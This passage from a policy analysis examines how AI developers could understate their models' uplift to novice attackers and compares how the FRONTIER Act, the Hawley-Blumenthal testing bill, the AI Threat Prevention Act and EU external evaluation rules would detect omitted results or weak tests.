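A company could also run several trials and publish only the one with the lowest result. If a model truly doubles novices' success, a trial with 80 people per group will measure less than a doubling about half the time. The lowest result from three such trials will be less than a doubling about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

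The FRONTIER Act would partly prevent this by requiring information on each assessment that a developer makes under its framework. But a company could still describe trials with inconvenient results as pilots that fell outside the framework. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by registering trials before they start, so that others can notice when a result never appears. A confidential register of uplift trials would let a regulator notice missing results in the same way, and would cost very little.

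### False statements and whistleblowers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" in a release report, except for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could convey a false impression with accurate numbers if it reported its model's small gain over a rival's model but left out a much larger gain over internet search. It could defend this by arguing that marginal uplift is a legitimate measure, so the rule would work much better if the law also specified which baselines a company must report.

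Another federal proposal, from Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford, would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission already pursues companies for misleading claims about their products, so it would be familiar with this kind of dispute, but not with the science of uplift.

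Staff may be the only people who know that a company cancelled a trial or left out a result. Neither Moran's bill nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act would protect them from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public send Commerce a confidential report, but only about a critical safety incident, and Commerce would not have to review it. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, which Van Beek wrote for the Future of Life Institute, calls for a whistleblower programme specific to AI.

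In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent audits. They said whistleblower protections also deserved attention, but did not include them in their minimum requests. For reports on uplift, these protections probably belong in the minimum, because an auditor may never hear about a trial that the company kept out of its records.

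Protection from retaliation also depends on what the law requires companies to do. If no law requires a trial, an employee who reveals that the company cancelled one has not revealed a violation.

### Audits and licensed verifiers

A developer can understate uplift by leaving out a result, choosing a flattering baseline, or running a test too weak to find much. Outside checks differ in which of these they would catch.

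The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to records, staff, systems and unredacted documents. The developer could forbid copying and note-taking or make the auditor work on its premises. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the findings.

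An auditor with that access could find that a company had left out a result its framework required. But the auditor judges only compliance and internal controls, so a company whose framework required only weak tests would pass, as it would under the Illinois law.

The bill is also unclear about how much of the audit officials would see. One clause gives them the redacted report, while another requires developers to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Commerce would need the unredacted version to judge an uplift result.

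The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. To get a licence, an organisation would submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use, and Commerce would have to find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. It would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

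Verifiers would have a good chance of catching an understated figure, because they could ask for the raw results, question the people who ran the trial and criticise the baseline. A developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" restrictions to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to disclose any material limits on its access. Commerce could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. That might include repeating an uplift trial, although the laboratory work alone could take two months.

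If new evidence showed that a model had a capability that invalidated a favourable assessment, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplementary report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, sale or internal use.

However, the verifier would not have to report an uplift figure. The bill's standard is whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could conclude that a very useful model met this standard even if it gave novices a lot of dangerous help. Commerce could fix this by writing rules that require assessment reports to include uplift results.

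Another weakness is that developers would choose their own verifiers, who might compete by being lenient. The main deterrent is losing the licence. Commerce's rules would have to provide for revocation if a verifier approved a model whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade more organisations to take on a risky job, but it removes one of the usual reasons to do it carefully.

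There might not be enough qualified verifiers either. The duty to hire one begins no earlier than a year after Commerce first licenses an organisation with capacity to do the work, so it might never begin if no suitable organisation applies. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

The states might not be able to fill the gap. The July text would stop them from imposing new requirements that developers disclose test results, undergo audits or report incidents related to catastrophic risk. That could displace Illinois's audit requirement. ARI and the other signatories want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed.

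### Testing by the government or before any use

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make the Energy Department responsible for testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in its programme and, on request, give it the model's code, training data and weights. The department would run classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and arrange independent and blind evaluations where feasible.

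No other American text described here offers comparable access. Officials with the weights could remove a model's refusals, train it further and give it more computing time than the developer did. They could also run their own uplift trials. A company would gain little by avoiding tests, because the government could find the uplift anyway.

But the programme might not correct a published figure that was too low. The bill doesn't tell the department to compare its findings with what a company has published, and the public might never see classified results. The bill also doesn't mention uplift. The department would have to estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including the "risk of weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist organisations and other adversaries of the U.S. government. Testers who followed that list might study skilled groups more closely than lone novices.

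The bill covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* bars developers from releasing a model unless they are taking part in the testing and have supplied what the department requested. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day. The article describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before sale, but the bill doesn't require the tests to finish before release or the model to pass them. A company that cooperated could legally sell a model that gave novices large uplift.

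The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Other senators were negotiating a stronger measure that month. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. This duty could increase the legal risk of not testing for uplift, because a company that had never tested would find it harder to convince a court that it had been careful.

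The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal from 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The testing requirement would cover models that a company uses internally but never sells, which a duty to publish at release would miss.

Independent testers could catch an understated figure if they had a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to run trials with people. If they could only question the finished product, they would probably miss the same things as the developer. A ban also raises the cost of a bad result. If the $50 million in the invented example became $5 billion, a company would have much more reason to influence its testers or withhold information from them, so their independence would matter more.

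### External evaluators in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice usually requires independent outside evaluations, but developers appoint the evaluators. The AI Office is now working out who should qualify. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which the office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, be skilled at assessing systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The 19 participating organisations generally liked the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how the office would score financial independence, which is a reasonable question if the developer pays for the evaluation.

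Besides the exemption for models similarly safe to an earlier one, developers can skip the outside evaluation if they could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator, according to an online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Publishing scores under the scoring system would make it harder for a developer to claim that no suitable evaluator exists, but a demanding standard would leave fewer organisations to choose from.

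An evaluator who runs separate tests can expose a weak test by the developer, but may also repeat the developer's mistakes. AISI describes guidance for third-party evaluators that covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and improve the methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators who followed it would be less likely to mistake a poorly tested model for a weak one. But they would need the developer's records as well as its model to find a result the developer had left out.

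| Check | Access | Would it catch an omitted result? | Would it catch a weak test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Records, staff, systems and unredacted documents | Probably, if the framework required that result | No, if the framework allowed the test |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The same, with tighter limits on what a developer can restrict | Probably | Probably, if the verifier's licensed methods cover uplift |
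| Hawley-Blumenthal testing | Code, training data and weights on request | Only if officials ask for the company's test records | Probably, but the public might not find out |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testing before use or deployment | Only if testers can see the company's records | Probably, if testers can run trials without safeguards |
| EU external evaluators | Independent evaluation of the model, with exemptions | Only with the developer's records | Possibly, depending on access and time |

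### Cost, trade secrets and speech

During the drafting of the EU Code, industry respondents objected that frequent assessments would take safety engineers away from their work to produce redundant documents. They also said the draft went too far in asking developers to give outside evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and largely unrestricted access. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* replies that independent assessment brings in the range of expertise the work needs and makes people more likely to trust the results.

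The objection about paperwork is stronger than the one about the cost of trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Two trials a year at that price would cost $11.4 million over three years, which is about 0.1% of the $10 billion in AI spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and about 1% of the $1 billion threshold for large developers. Delays could cost far more than the trials, which is a good reason to let a company file a preliminary result and finish the full trial after release, at least for models it can withdraw.

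Some opponents object to regulation more generally. According to Solender, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is de facto regulation, because developers must supply information or pay penalties, and that active regulation would surely follow. That seems fair, since the bill requires the Energy Department to recommend permanent rules. It is less persuasive as an objection to reporting alone, because Congress would still have to decide whether to adopt those rules.

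The risk to trade secrets depends on what a company must hand over. A company can report the share of novices who succeed with its model while revealing very little about how it built the model. Handing over the weights means handing over the model itself, yet the Hawley-Blumenthal bill contains no specific rules for protecting them on government computers. The FRONTIER Act's on-site inspections would be safer, and would be enough for checking the records of a trial.

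In the United States, companies might also challenge a duty to publish under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in X Corp. v. Bonta that X was likely to win such a challenge to a California requirement that social media platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A law that asked for numbers would probably be easier to defend, because a trial's success rate is closer to an ordinary factual disclosure than a company's view of what counts as hate speech. A law that made companies publish an opinion on whether a risk was acceptable would be more vulnerable.

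### Whether governments can do the checking

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a large testing programme without new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News points out. The Energy Department has powerful supercomputers and experience of national security research, so it is a plausible host. But Biometric Update expects both industry and civil liberties advocates to question putting an energy agency in charge of such approvals.

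Public Citizen raised a similar concern about the Great American AI Act, the draft that would block state laws on model development. According to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*, it objected that the draft would defer to federal testing and oversight frameworks that "do not yet exist". This is a strong argument against removing state duties before a federal replacement works, but a weaker one against building federal capacity, which has to begin at some point.

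Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, complained at a Princeton workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. She argued that this can bias evaluations and limit standardisation, and that third parties can offer more depth and independence.

Even the best testing before release can't replace later reports, because new tools and jailbreaks can increase a model's uplift months afterward. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, wants governments to combine such testing with reports of adverse events so that they can learn how the technology changes in use.

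A regulator with few staff could repeat a random sample of trials. If it repeated one in five and caught every understated figure in that sample, a company that saved $10 million by understating its result would lose money on average only if the penalty exceeded $50 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day, the fine for a continuing violation would pass $50 million after 50 days.

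A repeat trial would not always show who had been honest. With 80 people per group, two careful trials of the same model could easily give ratios of 1.3 and 3. A regulator should treat disagreement between trials as a reason to inspect the records, and penalize only companies that hid or altered their data.
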